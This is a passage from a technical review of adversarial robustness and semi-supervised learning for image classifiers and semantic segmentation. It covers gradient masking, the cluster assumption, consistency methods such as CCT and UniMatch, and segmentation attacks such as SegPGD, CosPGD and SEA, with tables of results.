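| Full TRADES | 84.92% | 56.43% | 91.63% | 55.28% |

Gradient masking is a more likely explanation for these figures than true robustness. The combined method's 74.04% on CIFAR-10 comes from a ResNet-18 with one-step attacks, yet it is slightly higher than the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues' record model achieved under AutoAttack in 2024.

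The loss itself encourages gradient masking, because it favours predictions so confident that PGD has only very small gradients to follow. Each cluster gets a weight that falls exponentially with its squared distance from the image's features, and these weights determine the class probabilities. With the CIFAR-10 settings, the loss on a training image reaches zero only when the combined weight of all the wrong classes' clusters is less than $e^{-12.5}$ (about four millionths) times the weight of the nearest correct cluster.

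Alfarra and colleagues also tried an attack designed against their method, which maximises the clustering loss instead of cross-entropy. It lowered the combined method's accuracy from 74.04% to 66.52% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.75% to 78.79% on SVHN. This attack may also have been too weak, because the clustering loss is exactly zero wherever the model is confident enough. An attack that starts there has no gradient to follow unless the researchers removed this cut-off.

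The SVHN results at other budgets also look odd. The combined method kept 71.45% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.1, which is larger than the distance of 0.094 between the closest SVHN training images from different classes. Most images from different classes are further apart, so this accuracy is possible, but it is far higher than adversarial training normally achieves. Alfarra and colleagues do not claim robustness beyond PGD and warn that other attacks may expose weaknesses.

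### Do clustered features cause robustness?

Adversarially trained models often have clustered features even without a penalty that encourages clustering. In *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) compared the average features of each class in ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Related classes were closer together in the adversarially trained networks, with animals in one group and vehicles in another. The same pattern appeared when they removed the non-linear parts of the network and compared the weights for each class.

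These clusters differ from the ones that ADR and ASCL are designed to produce. A robust model in this study places cats near dogs, whereas class clustering pushes every pair of classes apart. The groups do affect how attacks succeed. PGD often changed the model's prediction from one animal to another, but hardly ever from a vehicle to an animal or the reverse.

To test whether the grouping helps, Bai and colleagues added a penalty that makes the model's outputs for related classes more similar. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.58% to 47.21% for the best checkpoint and from 41.90% to 43.21% for the last one. Under PGD-20, the best checkpoint's accuracy rose by 2.4 points. These improvements are small, and the penalty acts on outputs instead of hidden features, so the results are weak evidence on whether clustered features cause robustness.

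The ASCL paper contains a more direct measurement. Bui and colleagues calculated the average distance between the features of images from the same class, divided it by the average distance between classes, and included attacked images in both averages. A lower ratio went with higher robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the ratios and the accuracies under 250-step PGD were:

| Training | Ratio | Under PGD |
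| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 48.1% |
| ADR | 0.63 | 51.5% |
| ASCL | 0.49 | 52.7% |
| ASCL, selective | 0.48 | 53.7% |

The order is the same in both columns, but the sizes of the changes don't match. ADR improves robust accuracy by 3.4 points with almost no change in the ratio, while ASCL cuts the ratio sharply and gains only another 1.2 points. The ratio is also partly a measure of robustness itself, because a successful attack usually moves an image's features towards another class, which raises the ratio. A low ratio may therefore be a consequence of robustness rather than its cause.

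Adversarial training brought images of the same class closer together, but it also brought different classes closer to each other. The undefended network had wider gaps between classes but almost no robustness, which suggests that wider gaps alone do not make a network robust.

A measure that uses only clean images avoids the circularity. Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models*, tested one on 12 ImageNet classifiers that had no adversarial training. They grouped each model's features with two clustering algorithms and measured cluster purity, the share of images that belong to the most common class in their cluster. They combined the two purity scores, divided the result by the model's clean accuracy, and compared this ratio with the share of clean accuracy the model kept on altered images.

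The purity score explained 87% of the variation between models on images with ordinary corruptions such as fog and blur. It explained less for adversarial attacks, at most 66% for DeepFool, an iterative attack, and 44% for the fast gradient sign method. A simpler measure, the overlap between within-class and between-class distances, explained only 27% even for ordinary corruptions. Class-clustering penalties are designed to reduce something close to this overlap.

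The comparison covers only twelve models, ranging from AlexNet, an early network with 56.4% accuracy, to a small transformer with 81.2%. Newer models may have both purer clusters and better resistance to weak attacks for unrelated reasons. Controlled training experiments are better evidence about cause. In those experiments, clustering the features of clean images produced no robustness, but clustering the features of attacked images helped a little.

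### Attacks aimed at features

Attacks can also use a network's hidden features to find errors that PGD misses. Jin, Zhang and colleagues studied one such attack, LAFEAT, in *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective*. LAFEAT uses information from the intermediate layers as well as the final output. At every layer, they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average features. In adversarially trained networks, the accuracy of this simple classifier rose with depth until it roughly matched the full network's, but under LAFEAT the two accuracies no longer converged.

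Jin and colleagues think adversarial training covers too narrow a range of perturbations. They tracked 100 steps of PGD on four types of adversarially trained network and found that, on average, the attack moved every layer's features in a direction similar to the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at that layer. An attack with a different loss can move the features in directions that training has neglected. They therefore add the distance between an image's features and the average features of its class to the adversarial training loss. They report that this improves robustness to ordinary attacks and to LAFEAT.

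LAFEAT still perturbs pixels within a budget, so if it fools a model that PGD couldn't, the PGD score overestimated the model's robustness. This matters particularly for feature penalties, because a defence can make the output harder to attack using the output's gradient while earlier layers remain vulnerable.

In *Cluster-Guided Adversarial Perturbations for Robust Contrastive Learning*, Seo, Han and colleagues attack features without using labels. Their method, CGACL, first trains an encoder by contrastive learning on randomly distorted images and sorts the features into clusters. For each image, it then searches for a perturbation that moves the features away from their own cluster and towards a distant one. In a preliminary test at 8/255, these perturbations fooled a classifier built on the encoder more often than existing label-free attacks did, provided the target cluster was far enough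 away.

CGACL then uses these perturbations to train a robust encoder, still without labels. Seo and colleagues freeze the encoder and train a linear head on clean, labelled images only, so any robustness has to come from the features. The table compares CGACL with DeACL, an earlier method whose attack makes an image's features as dissimilar as possible from those a fixed encoder gives the clean image. All the networks are ResNet-18s.

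| Dataset | DeACL, clean | DeACL, AutoAttack | CGACL, clean | CGACL, AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.17% | 45.31% | 83.19% | 50.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.79% | 20.34% | 51.56% | 23.12% |
| STL-10 | 80.87% | 58.50% | 84.68% | 66.09% |
| ImageNet-100 | 48.28% | 17.40% | 56.66% | 23.90% |

On CIFAR-10, CGACL's 50.09% is close to the 48.81% that Bui and colleagues measured for adversarial training with labels on a ResNet-18. The training details differ, so the small lead means little, but feature-level training against strong attacks clearly can make an encoder robust by itself. In the ADR and ASCL experiments, adversarial training already provided most of the robustness, which may be why their feature penalties added so little.

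The exact clusters don't seem to matter much. Seo and colleagues varied how far away the target cluster had to be, and CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 49.16% and 50.59%. The clusters also matched the classes imperfectly, with a purity of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, yet CGACL beat DeACL on both. On STL-10, where the gain was largest, the unlabelled images include objects such as buses and bears that belong to none of the ten labelled classes.

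CGACL had higher accuracy under AutoAttack than DeACL on all six network architectures that Seo and colleagues tried, leading by 1.0 to 4.8 points on CIFAR-10. The lead was smallest on VGG16, an older convolutional network. Both methods did much worse on a small vision transformer than on the ResNets: CGACL reached 35.71% under AutoAttack and DeACL 33.59%.

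## Does the cluster assumption hold for individual pixels?

The cluster assumption fails for individual pixels when we compare the raw image patches around them. It seems to hold in the features of a trained segmentation network, but the evidence is weak because the network had already learned from labels to separate the classes, and because the distances measured between neighbouring positions are not the same as data density. Consistency training improves segmentation in both spaces, so it can work without a visible gap between classes.

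Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image a class, such as road, car or sky. *UniMatch V2* (Yang, Zhao and Zhao, 2024) reports that labelling one image from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with 19 classes, takes about 1.5 hours. The usual measure of accuracy is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region by the number in either, then averages over the classes. All the scores below are for clean images.

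### Why neighbouring patches look alike

French and colleagues treat segmentation as patch classification, in which the network predicts the class of a pixel from the patch centred on it. Moving the patch one pixel to the right barely changes its contents, but the label changes if the old centre was on the road and the new one is on the pavement.

If a sparse region separated the classes, the L2 distance between the patch around a pixel and the patches around its four immediate neighbours should be unusually large along the edges of objects. On Cityscapes, with patches of 225×225 pixels, a realistic size for a network's receptive field, the distances had little to do with whether the central pixels belonged to the same class.

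The reason is simple arithmetic. Let $\Delta_x I$ be the difference between each pixel and its neighbour to the right. The distance between two horizontally adjacent patches is then

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{\text{patch}} (\Delta_x I)^2}.$$

An object's edge adds large differences to this sum for every patch that contains the edge, wherever the patch is centred. Moving the patch by one pixel replaces only one of its 225 columns, so the distance changes gradually across the image, even at the edge.

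French and colleagues also compared patches across images, using 1,000 pairs of patches centred on neighbouring pixels on opposite sides of a class boundary. The distance between the two patches in a pair was about a third of the distance from one of them to the closest patch of its own class in any other image. A classifier therefore has to fit its boundary between two patches that are close together, and angle it accurately enough to correctly classify patches from other images, which are much further away.

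Two neighbouring pixels of the same class would probably be just as close, so the ratio mostly reflects how similar adjacent patches are. This similarity still breaks the cluster assumption, because a chain of nearly identical patches runs from one class into the other, and under the assumption they should all share a label.

### Consistency without a gap

In experiments with points in a plane, French and colleagues found that random noise did harm when there was no gap between the classes. They also tried keeping only the perturbations that left a point at about the same distance from the true boundary, and the learned boundary then matched the true one well. This method isn't usable in practice because the true boundary is unknown, but the result suggests looking for perturbations that vary widely, rarely change the true class, and leave the image plausible.

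CutMix fits this description fairly well. It pastes a rectangle from image $x_b$ onto image $x_a$, and does the same with the predictions of a Mean Teacher model $g$. The penalty is

$$\big\lVert \text{mix}\big(g(x_a), g(x_b), M\big) - f\big(\text{mix}(x_a, x_b, M)\big) \big\rVert^2, \qquad \text{mix}(a,b,M) = (1-M)\odot a + M \odot b,$$

where $f$ is the network in training and the mask $M$ is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside it. Each pixel keeps its class, but many pixels get new surroundings. Cutout, a simpler method, blanks out a rectangle and ignores the predictions inside it. For VAT, French and colleagues searched for the perturbation of the whole image that most changed the average prediction over all its pixels.

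The table compares these methods on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes plus background, and on ISIC, a set of skin images where the task is to outline a lesion. The PASCAL columns give mIoU with 1/100 and 1/8 of the 10,582 training images labelled. The ISIC column gives the overlap for the lesion class with 50 labelled images.

| Training | PASCAL, 1/100 | PASCAL, 1/8 | ISIC |
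| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled images only | 33.09% | 60.56% | 67.64% |
| Standard augmentation | 32.40% | 60.66% | 71.40% |
| VAT | 38.81% | 62.93% | 69.09% |
| Cutout | 48.73% | 66.79% | 68.76% |
| CutMix | 53.79% | 67.60% | 74.57% |

VAT helped on both datasets, but on PASCAL it scored far below the two mask-based methods. The ISIC scores varied by up to about four points between runs, so the order of the methods below CutMix is uncertain. French and colleagues first guessed that CutMix works by simulating objects that hide one another. They dropped this explanation because CutMix also did best on skin images, where nothing hides the lesion.

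Standard augmentation, here meaning geometric changes such as shifts and rotations, had almost no effect on PASCAL. Grubišić and colleagues got competitive results from image perturbations alone by combining geometric warps with strong changes to colour and brightness. Most of the gain came from the colour and brightness changes, which makes sense because they can alter an image a great deal without moving the edge of any object. They also found it better to perturb only the image given to the network in training and to compute the target from the clean image. In a toy example with two half-moons, perturbing the target's input instead pushed some points towards labelled examples of the other class, and the model misclassified many of them.

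### Distances between features

Ouali, Hudelot and Tami (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Consistency Training*, tested whether the gap between classes that is missing in pixels appears in a network's features. For each position in an image, they computed the average distance to its eight neighbours, first using 20×20 patches of pixels and then using features. The features were 2,048 numbers per position, taken from the encoder of a segmentation network trained on COCO, a large labelled dataset. Large distances lined up with the edges of objects in the feature maps but not in the pixel maps, and Ouali and colleagues concluded that the cluster assumption holds for the encoder's outputs.

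They based cross-consistency training (CCT) on this finding. The network has one encoder, a main decoder that turns features into a class for each pixel, and several auxiliary decoders used only in training. A training step works as follows:

1. The encoder and main decoder learn from a labelled image in the ordinary way.
2. The encoder turns an unlabelled image into features $z$, and the main decoder predicts a class for each pixel from them.
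3. Each auxiliary decoder makes its own prediction from a perturbed copy of $z$.
4. The penalty is the mean squared difference between the auxiliary predictions and the main one. It trains the encoder and the auxiliary decoders, but not the main decoder.

The seven kinds of perturbation include noise proportional to each feature, random dropout, removal of the most active regions, and masks that hide either the detected objects or their surroundings. There is also an adversarial perturbation, which uses VAT's method to search for the small change to the features that most alters an auxiliary decoder's prediction.

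On CamVid, a small set of driving scenes, training with any of the seven perturbations beat training on labelled images alone, by up to 21 points when there were only 20 labels. On PASCAL with 1,000 labels, the gains were 10 to 15 points. The choice of perturbation made little difference. The adversarial one had no clear advantage over random noise, and combining all seven added only a little more.

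A separate comparison on PASCAL tested CCT against older consistency methods. The scores are mIoU.

| Training | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled images only | 51.4% | 59.2% |
| Mean Teacher | 51.3% | 59.4% |
| VAT on images | 50.0% | 57.9% |
| CCT, KL divergence | 54.0% | 62.5% |
| CCT, squared difference | 58.6% | 64.4% |

Ouali and colleagues take this as confirmation that consistency should be applied in feature space. But their VAT baseline used the KL divergence, which also worked badly for CCT. When both methods use it, CCT's lead over VAT falls from 8.6 points to 4.0 with 500 labels, and from 6.5 to 4.6 with 1,000. The Mean Teacher baseline apparently added no noise to the images, so the comparison includes no strong image perturbation such as CutMix. VAT on images also did better in French and colleagues' experiments, where it added 5.7 points on PASCAL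 with the fewest labels. The table is decent evidence that CCT works, but not that consistency on images has to fail.

### Tissue and satellite images

In *Consistency Regularisation in Varying Contexts and Feature Perturbations for Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Bashir, Qaiser and colleagues (2023) made the same kind of distance maps for microscope images of breast cancer tissue. Again, the class boundaries were much clearer in features than in pixels. However, the features came from their own trained model, whose loss explicitly pushes apart the features of pixels with different predicted classes, so we would expect the boundaries to show up there.

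In Bashir and colleagues' tests, though, CCT was less accurate than ordinary training on the labelled images. With labelled images from one-eighth of the hospitals, CCT scored 22.84% mIoU and ordinary training scored 40.99%; with half the hospitals, the scores were 29.78% and 56.26%. They blame CCT's heavy perturbations, which pull features together without also pushing different classes apart. But they trained every method with the same settings, so CCT may have been badly tuned. Adding a cross-consistency penalty to their own method, which already had two other penalties on unlabelled images, raised its score by 1.0 to 1.3 points.

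*Revisiting Consistency Regularization for Semi-supervised Change Detection in Remote Sensing Images* (Bandara and Patel, 2022) examines the cluster assumption for pairs of satellite images taken at different times, where the task is to mark the buildings that have changed. Bandara and Patel subtracted one image's features from the other's and mapped the distances between neighbouring positions in the result. The distances were large in the changed areas, and they concluded that the cluster assumption holds for these feature differences.

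This should not count as a replication of Ouali and colleagues' finding, because Bandara and Patel take a large distance between neighbours as a sign of high density, while Ouali and colleagues take it as a sign of low density. Bandara and Patel also look for a difference between the whole changed area and the unchanged area, rather than for a band of low density along the class boundary as Ouali and colleagues do. Such a difference could exist without any sparse region between the two classes.

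Their method still improved accuracy. With labels for 10% of LEVIR, a set of building images, it raised the intersection over union for changed areas from 66.8% to 75.5%. Random feature noise alone reached 74.7%, and adding VAT's search to the other perturbations contributed only the last 0.4 points.

### Is the gap in the features real?

An encoder trained to label pixels will tend to produce large steps at class boundaries whether or not the data had a gap to begin with. Suppose that the decoder is linear, with weight vectors $w_a$ and $w_b$ for two classes. Pixels $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on opposite sides of a boundary, and the network classifies each correctly with a margin of at least $m$ between the two class scores. Then

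$$(w_a - w_b)^\top (z_i - z_j) \ge 2m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert \ge \frac{2m}{\lVert w_a - w_b \rVert}.$$

The encoder's features have to change abruptly at the boundary because the labels do. In the network that Ouali and colleagues measured, the layers after the encoder could produce some of this change, but training still pushes the encoder's features to change sharply there.

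Ouali and colleagues' appendix supports this explanation. They drew the same maps for networks trained to classify whole images and to detect objects, and the class boundaries in those maps did not line up with large distances. They describe the alignment as unique to segmentation networks. The simplest reason is that only segmentation networks learn from labels for individual pixels.

One reasonable defence of CCT is that it perturbs features, so it needs a gap only between features, even if labels created that gap. The encoder could learn to separate the classes on the labelled images, and consistency could then extend the separation to the unlabelled ones. The maps don't show how much of a gap exists when the consistency penalty starts to act, because the measured encoder had learned from COCO, which has about 118,000 training images, while CCT had at most 1,500 labelled images on PASCAL.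 CCT also starts with an encoder trained to classify whole images, and the boundaries did not show up in that kind of network.

Another problem is that the distance between neighbouring positions doesn't measure density. The cluster assumption concerns the probability density of the data, as *Minimum Density Hyperplanes* (2015) states, which depends on every pixel in every image. Suppose each feature is a single number. In every image the background has the value $t$ and the object $t+1$, but $t$ varies evenly from 0 to 10 between images. Each image then has a clear step at the edge of the object, but across all the images the values fill the whole range from 0 to 11, with no gap and with the two classes almost completely mixed.

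Real features are unlikely to be this bad, because if they were, the network could not label pixels accurately. Distances between neighbours can also indicate density fairly well when the neighbours are among the closest points in the whole dataset. French and colleagues' comparison across images suggests that patches of pixels roughly meet this condition. Nobody made the same check for the features, where training should bring together pixels of the same class from different images. The distance maps are therefore better evidence that patches have no gap between them than that features have one.

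Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Uncharted*, estimate the density of the features directly. They train a normalising flow, an invertible network $\varphi$ that maps each feature vector $v$ to a point in a space with a known density $p_Z$. The density of the features is then

$$p(v) = p_Z(\varphi(v)) \cdot \left| \det \frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial v} \right|.$$

Their method moves each feature vector a fixed distance in the direction where density falls fastest, and trains the decoder to keep the same prediction. This should push the decision boundary further into the sparse region. The next table compares this perturbation with other feature perturbations on PASCAL, each added to the same image-level consistency method.

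| Feature perturbation | 366 labels | 732 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.44% | 77.56% |
| Uniform noise | 75.69% | 78.52% |
| VAT | 76.87% | 78.38% |
| Dropout of half the channels | 77.76% | 80.38% |
| Towards lower density | 79.51% | 81.21% |

The direction of the perturbation clearly matters, and the direction of falling density scores about three points higher than VAT's adversarial direction. This is the best evidence here that feature density carries useful information, but it doesn't show that the classes form natural clusters. The known density $p_Z$ is a mixture with one Gaussian per class, and the flow learns to map each labelled feature to its own class's Gaussian, so the method partly assumes the clusters it uses. Wang and colleagues report the effect on accuracy but not whether pixels at object edges have low density.

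### Combining image and feature perturbations

*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Consistency in Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) found that image perturbations worked better than feature perturbations. If consistency needed a gap, image perturbations should do much worse. The paper adapted FixMatch to segmentation, with colour changes and CutMix as the strong distortions, and compared it with a version that replaces these distortions with dropout on the features. The table gives mIoU on PASCAL.

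| Perturbation | 183 labels | 366 labels | 1,464 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No strong perturbation | 52.7% | 65.5% | 74.6% |
| Features only | 69.6% | 74.0% | 78.9% |
| Images only (FixMatch) | 73.0% | 75.5% | 79.2% |
| Both, in separate passes | 75.8% | 77.5% | 80.1% |

Perturbing either the images or the features gives most of the benefit, and perturbing the images works slightly better. Combining the two works best, and not only because the network trains on more altered versions of each image. The full method, UniMatch, uses two distorted images and one set of perturbed features, and scored 77.2% with 183 labels. Using three distorted images and no feature perturbation scored 76.4%.

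The gap between classes also does not easily explain where perturbing the features works best. The classes should be furthest apart just before the final classifier, but dropout there scored only 72.2% with 183 labels, compared with 75.8% between the encoder and the decoder. A likely reason is that when the perturbation comes just before the classifier, the decoder learns from it only to produce features that suit the last layer.

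UniMatch also did better on satellite images than the method of Bandara and Patel, who had avoided perturbing the images because this might introduce false changes and confuse the network. With 5% of the labels on WHU, another set of building images, UniMatch scored 77.5% for changed areas and their method scored 65.8%, even though the labels-only baseline was slightly lower in the UniMatch experiment.

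UniMatch V2 simplifies the method by applying image distortions and feature dropout in the same pass. It splits the feature channels into two halves, each of which must produce the right prediction without the other. Separate passes had worked better in the earlier UniMatch experiments, so the best way to combine the perturbations may depend on the rest of the network.

The choice of encoder now seems to matter more than these details. Replacing UniMatch's encoder with DINOv2, which learned from a very large set of unlabelled images, raised mIoU by over 3 points on PASCAL and 4 on Cityscapes, even with half as many parameters. New methods with the old encoder had typically added about half a point. An encoder like DINOv2 would also allow a fairer test of the cluster assumption. It is trained without pixel labels, so any sparse region between classes in its features could not have come from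 segmentation training.

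## How well do segmentation models withstand attack?

At the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, a strong attack makes segmentation models trained in the ordinary way mislabel nearly every pixel. Adversarial training helps, but many early robustness scores came from attacks that were too weak, and even the best models tend to lose small objects under attack. There seems to be no published test of whether consistency on images or on features makes a semi-supervised segmentation model more robust, so for now any answer has to be inferred from classifiers and fully supervised segmentation.

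### Attacking every pixel at once

An attack on a classifier has to change one label, while an attack on a segmentation model tries to change 100,000 or more with a single perturbation. The simplest approach is to run PGD on the average cross-entropy over all $N$ pixels,

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i, \qquad L_i = -\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class of pixel $i$.

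This works badly because pixels that the attack has already caused the model to misclassify dominate the gradient. The derivative of $L_i$ with respect to the true class's score has size $1 - p_i$. A pixel that the model still labels correctly with 99% confidence contributes 0.01, and a misclassified pixel with $p_i = 0.01$ contributes 0.99. The attack therefore mostly increases the loss on pixels that are already misclassified. An attack on a classifier doesn't have this problem, since it succeeds as soon as the one label changes.

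A segmentation network uses a wide area of the image to label each pixel, and in a transformer every position can draw on every other, so a perturbation in one region can change labels far away. This context can also protect a pixel. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, argue that networks use neighbouring pixels to correct local errors, which smooths out the effect of a perturbation. Their attack, EroSeg, starts with pixels that the network labels correctly but with confidence below 0.8. It raises this threshold at every step so that errors spread from uncertain pixels into more stable regions.

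### How SegPGD and CosPGD reweight the loss

SegPGD, from Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, gives correct and fooled pixels different weights. If $P^T$ is the set of pixels that the model currently labels correctly and $P^F$ is the set it gets wrong, the loss is

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{N}\sum_{i\in P^T} L_i + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i\in P^F} L_i, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T},$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the total number of steps. At the first step $\lambda = 0$, so only correct pixels count. By the last step $\lambda$ is close to 1/2, and both groups count almost equally. Gu and colleagues also tried keeping $\lambda$ at zero throughout, but pixels that the attack had fooled and then ignored could become correct again.

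CosPGD, from Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replaces this two-way split with a continuous weight. It multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities $\mathbf{p}_i$ and the true label $\mathbf{y}_i$, written as a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

$$\sum_{i} \cos(\mathbf{p}_i, \mathbf{y}_i)\, L_i, \qquad \cos(\mathbf{p}_i, \mathbf{y}_i) = \frac{p_i}{\lVert \mathbf{p}_i \rVert_2}.$$

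The weight is close to 1 for a confidently correct pixel and close to 0 for a confidently fooled one.

The next table shows how much each of three example pixels contributes to the gradient under each attack when only two classes have nonzero probability and CosPGD's weight is treated as a constant. Only the ratios within a row matter, because PGD uses the gradient's sign, not its size.

| Attack | Correct, $p_i = 0.99$ | Correct, $p_i = 0.6$ | Fooled, $p_i = 0.01$ |
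| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 0.010 | 0.400 | 0.990 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0.010 | 0.400 | 0 |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.008 | 0.300 | 0.248 |
| CosPGD | 0.010 | 0.333 | 0.010 |

The fooled pixel still contributes 33 times as much as the confidently correct one halfway through a SegPGD attack. The two contribute equally under CosPGD, which focuses mostly on pixels near a decision boundary.

Agnihotri and colleagues attacked an undefended DeepLabv3 network on PASCAL VOC, using 100-step attacks with a perturbation size of about 8/255. Its mIoU fell to 6.79% under PGD, 2.69% under SegPGD and almost zero under CosPGD.

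On robust models, how an attack takes its steps can matter as much as its loss. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) found CosPGD weaker than SegPGD. At a budget of 12/255, CosPGD left their own robust PASCAL VOC model with 56.6% of pixels correct, compared with 45.3% for SegPGD. In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) attacked the same model but gave every attack an adaptive step size and a budget that starts large and shrinks to the permitted size. CosPGD then left 34.6% of pixels correct and SegPGD 35.9%. Plain cross-entropy with the same changes left 53.1%.

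Croce and colleagues combine three attacks in the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), which plays the role that AutoAttack plays for classifiers:

- One maximises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the prediction and the true label. Its gradient vanishes for confidently fooled pixels, so it needs no explicit weights.
- One uses cross-entropy but leaves out every pixel that is already wrong.
- One does the same but divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels in its class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. This targets mIoU.

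Each attack runs for 300 steps, and SEA keeps the most damaging result for each image. Because mIoU depends on all the images together, SEA searches for a damaging combination of results for that metric. SEA has no gradient-free attack, so it could overestimate the robustness of a model that masks its gradients. Croce and colleagues consider this unlikely for adversarially trained models.

TsallisPGD, the attack that Matyasko and colleagues propose, weights each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by $p_i^{1-q}$ and raises $q$ from −2 to 1 during the attack. At the start, pixels with $p_i$ around 0.75 contribute most to the gradient, and by the end the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. EroSeg does nearly the opposite, starting with uncertain pixels and adding confident ones later, so it isn't settled which pixels an attack should target first. TsallisPGD has been tested more widely, and it had the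 best average rank of six attacks over 21 combinations of model, dataset and budget. But a single attack doesn't replace an ensemble. At 8/255, TsallisPGD left Croce and colleagues' PASCAL VOC model with 39.0% mIoU, while the SEA ensemble left it with 34.6%.

### What the scores measure

Robustness scores for segmentation are pixel accuracy, the share of pixels the model still labels correctly, and mean intersection over union (mIoU), both measured under a stated attack and budget. Either score can overstate a model's robustness.

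Pixel accuracy is misleading when one class covers most of the image. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) reports that 74% of the pixels in the PASCAL VOC validation set are background. A model that labels everything as background therefore has 74% pixel accuracy, whether or not the images are attacked, but an mIoU of about 3.5%, because it scores zero on the other 20 classes.

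The usual mIoU is insensitive to the loss of small objects, because it adds up each class's pixels over the whole test set before dividing. Suppose one image shows a bird of 10,000 pixels and four others each show a bird of 100 pixels. If an attack makes the model miss the four small birds but still segment the large one perfectly, the class scores 10,000/10,400, or 96%. Averaging the five images' separate scores gives 20%.

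Halmosi and colleagues measured both the usual mIoU and the image-wise version on Croce and colleagues' smallest PASCAL VOC model at 8/255, using ten attacks and keeping the worst result for each image. The usual mIoU fell from 72.09% to 32.79%, but the image-wise version fell from 74.07% to 13.20%. The predicted masks also showed this difference, as small birds disappeared entirely and a large bird mostly survived. For finding pedestrians in a street scene, the image-wise score is probably more relevant.

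### Why early scores were too high

Early tests made segmentation models look naturally more robust than classifiers, largely because the attacks used few steps. The next table gives mIoU on Cityscapes at 8/255 for PSPNet, a widely used segmentation network, after three kinds of adversarial training. DDC-AT was the first adversarial training method designed for segmentation. The middle columns come from Gu and colleagues, and the last comes from Halmosi and colleagues, who used ten attacks.

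| Training | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-40 | PGD-100 | Ten attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, three steps | 28.79% | 17.3% | 9.29% | 3.95% | 0.04% |
| DDC-AT | 24.40% | 20.90% | 17.93% | 12.97% | 0.01% |
| SegPGD, three steps | 33.52% | 25.23% | 19.22% | 13.04% | 0.01% |

Only the DDC-AT row uses the same released model throughout. Halmosi and colleagues retrained the SegPGD model because the original wasn't public, and they also prepared the images differently. But the scores were still falling at 100 steps, so the near-zero results aren't surprising.

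The choice of attack can matter even more than the number of steps. When Halmosi and colleagues attacked the DDC-AT version of DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes, one older method lowered the image-wise mIoU only from a clean score of 49.63% to 45.29%, while one of their own attacks lowered it to 0.64%. No single attack was best against every model.

DDC-AT does protect against much smaller perturbations. At a budget of 0.25/255, a quarter of one brightness level, Matyasko and colleagues measured 32.8% mIoU for the DDC-AT version of PSPNet on Cityscapes and 5.6% for the undefended version. At 1/255, the DDC-AT version fell to 2.1%.

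Some recent results have the same weakness as the early ones. Song and colleagues use EroSeg for adversarial training and test the models with at most 20 PGD steps. Their best DeepLabv3 model on PASCAL VOC scores 39.88% after ten steps and 26.59% after 20, so its score would probably fall much further under a longer attack. Their training also mixes clean and attacked images, and models trained that way showed no robustness in Halmosi and colleagues' tests.

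*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) tests models with the one-step fast gradient sign method. The transformer models trained on images with altered textures dropped to about 80% of their clean accuracy and stayed there as the perturbation grew. That plateau is a warning sign that the attack is failing, so this result is weak evidence of robustness.

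### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training works for segmentation if the attacks are strong enough and enough of the training images are attacked. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, concluded that models gain no robustness unless they train exclusively on attacked images. In the 2024 experiments, models trained on half clean and half attacked images fell to almost zero on every measure. The Cityscapes PSPNet trained only on SegPGD attacks reached 20.29% mIoU under the ten attacks, but its clean mIoU was 31.19%, less than half that of the undefended model.

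Croce and colleagues got much better results by starting from an encoder, or backbone, that had been adversarially trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Segmentation models usually start from an ImageNet encoder trained without attacks. Croce and colleagues then added a randomly initialised decoder and continued adversarial training on the segmentation task, attacking every training image using ordinary PGD with a budget of 4/255.

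The table gives their results on PASCAL VOC for a model with a small ConvNeXt backbone (a modern convolutional network) and a UPerNet decoder. Each cell shows pixel accuracy, then mIoU. The attacks come from SEA.

| Backbone | Attack steps in training | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4 / 77.4 | 2.6 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9 / 75.9 | 86.7 / 60.8 | 50.2 / 21.0 |
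| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1 / 76.3 | 86.5 / 59.6 | 44.1 / 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9 / 73.1 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 65.3 / 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
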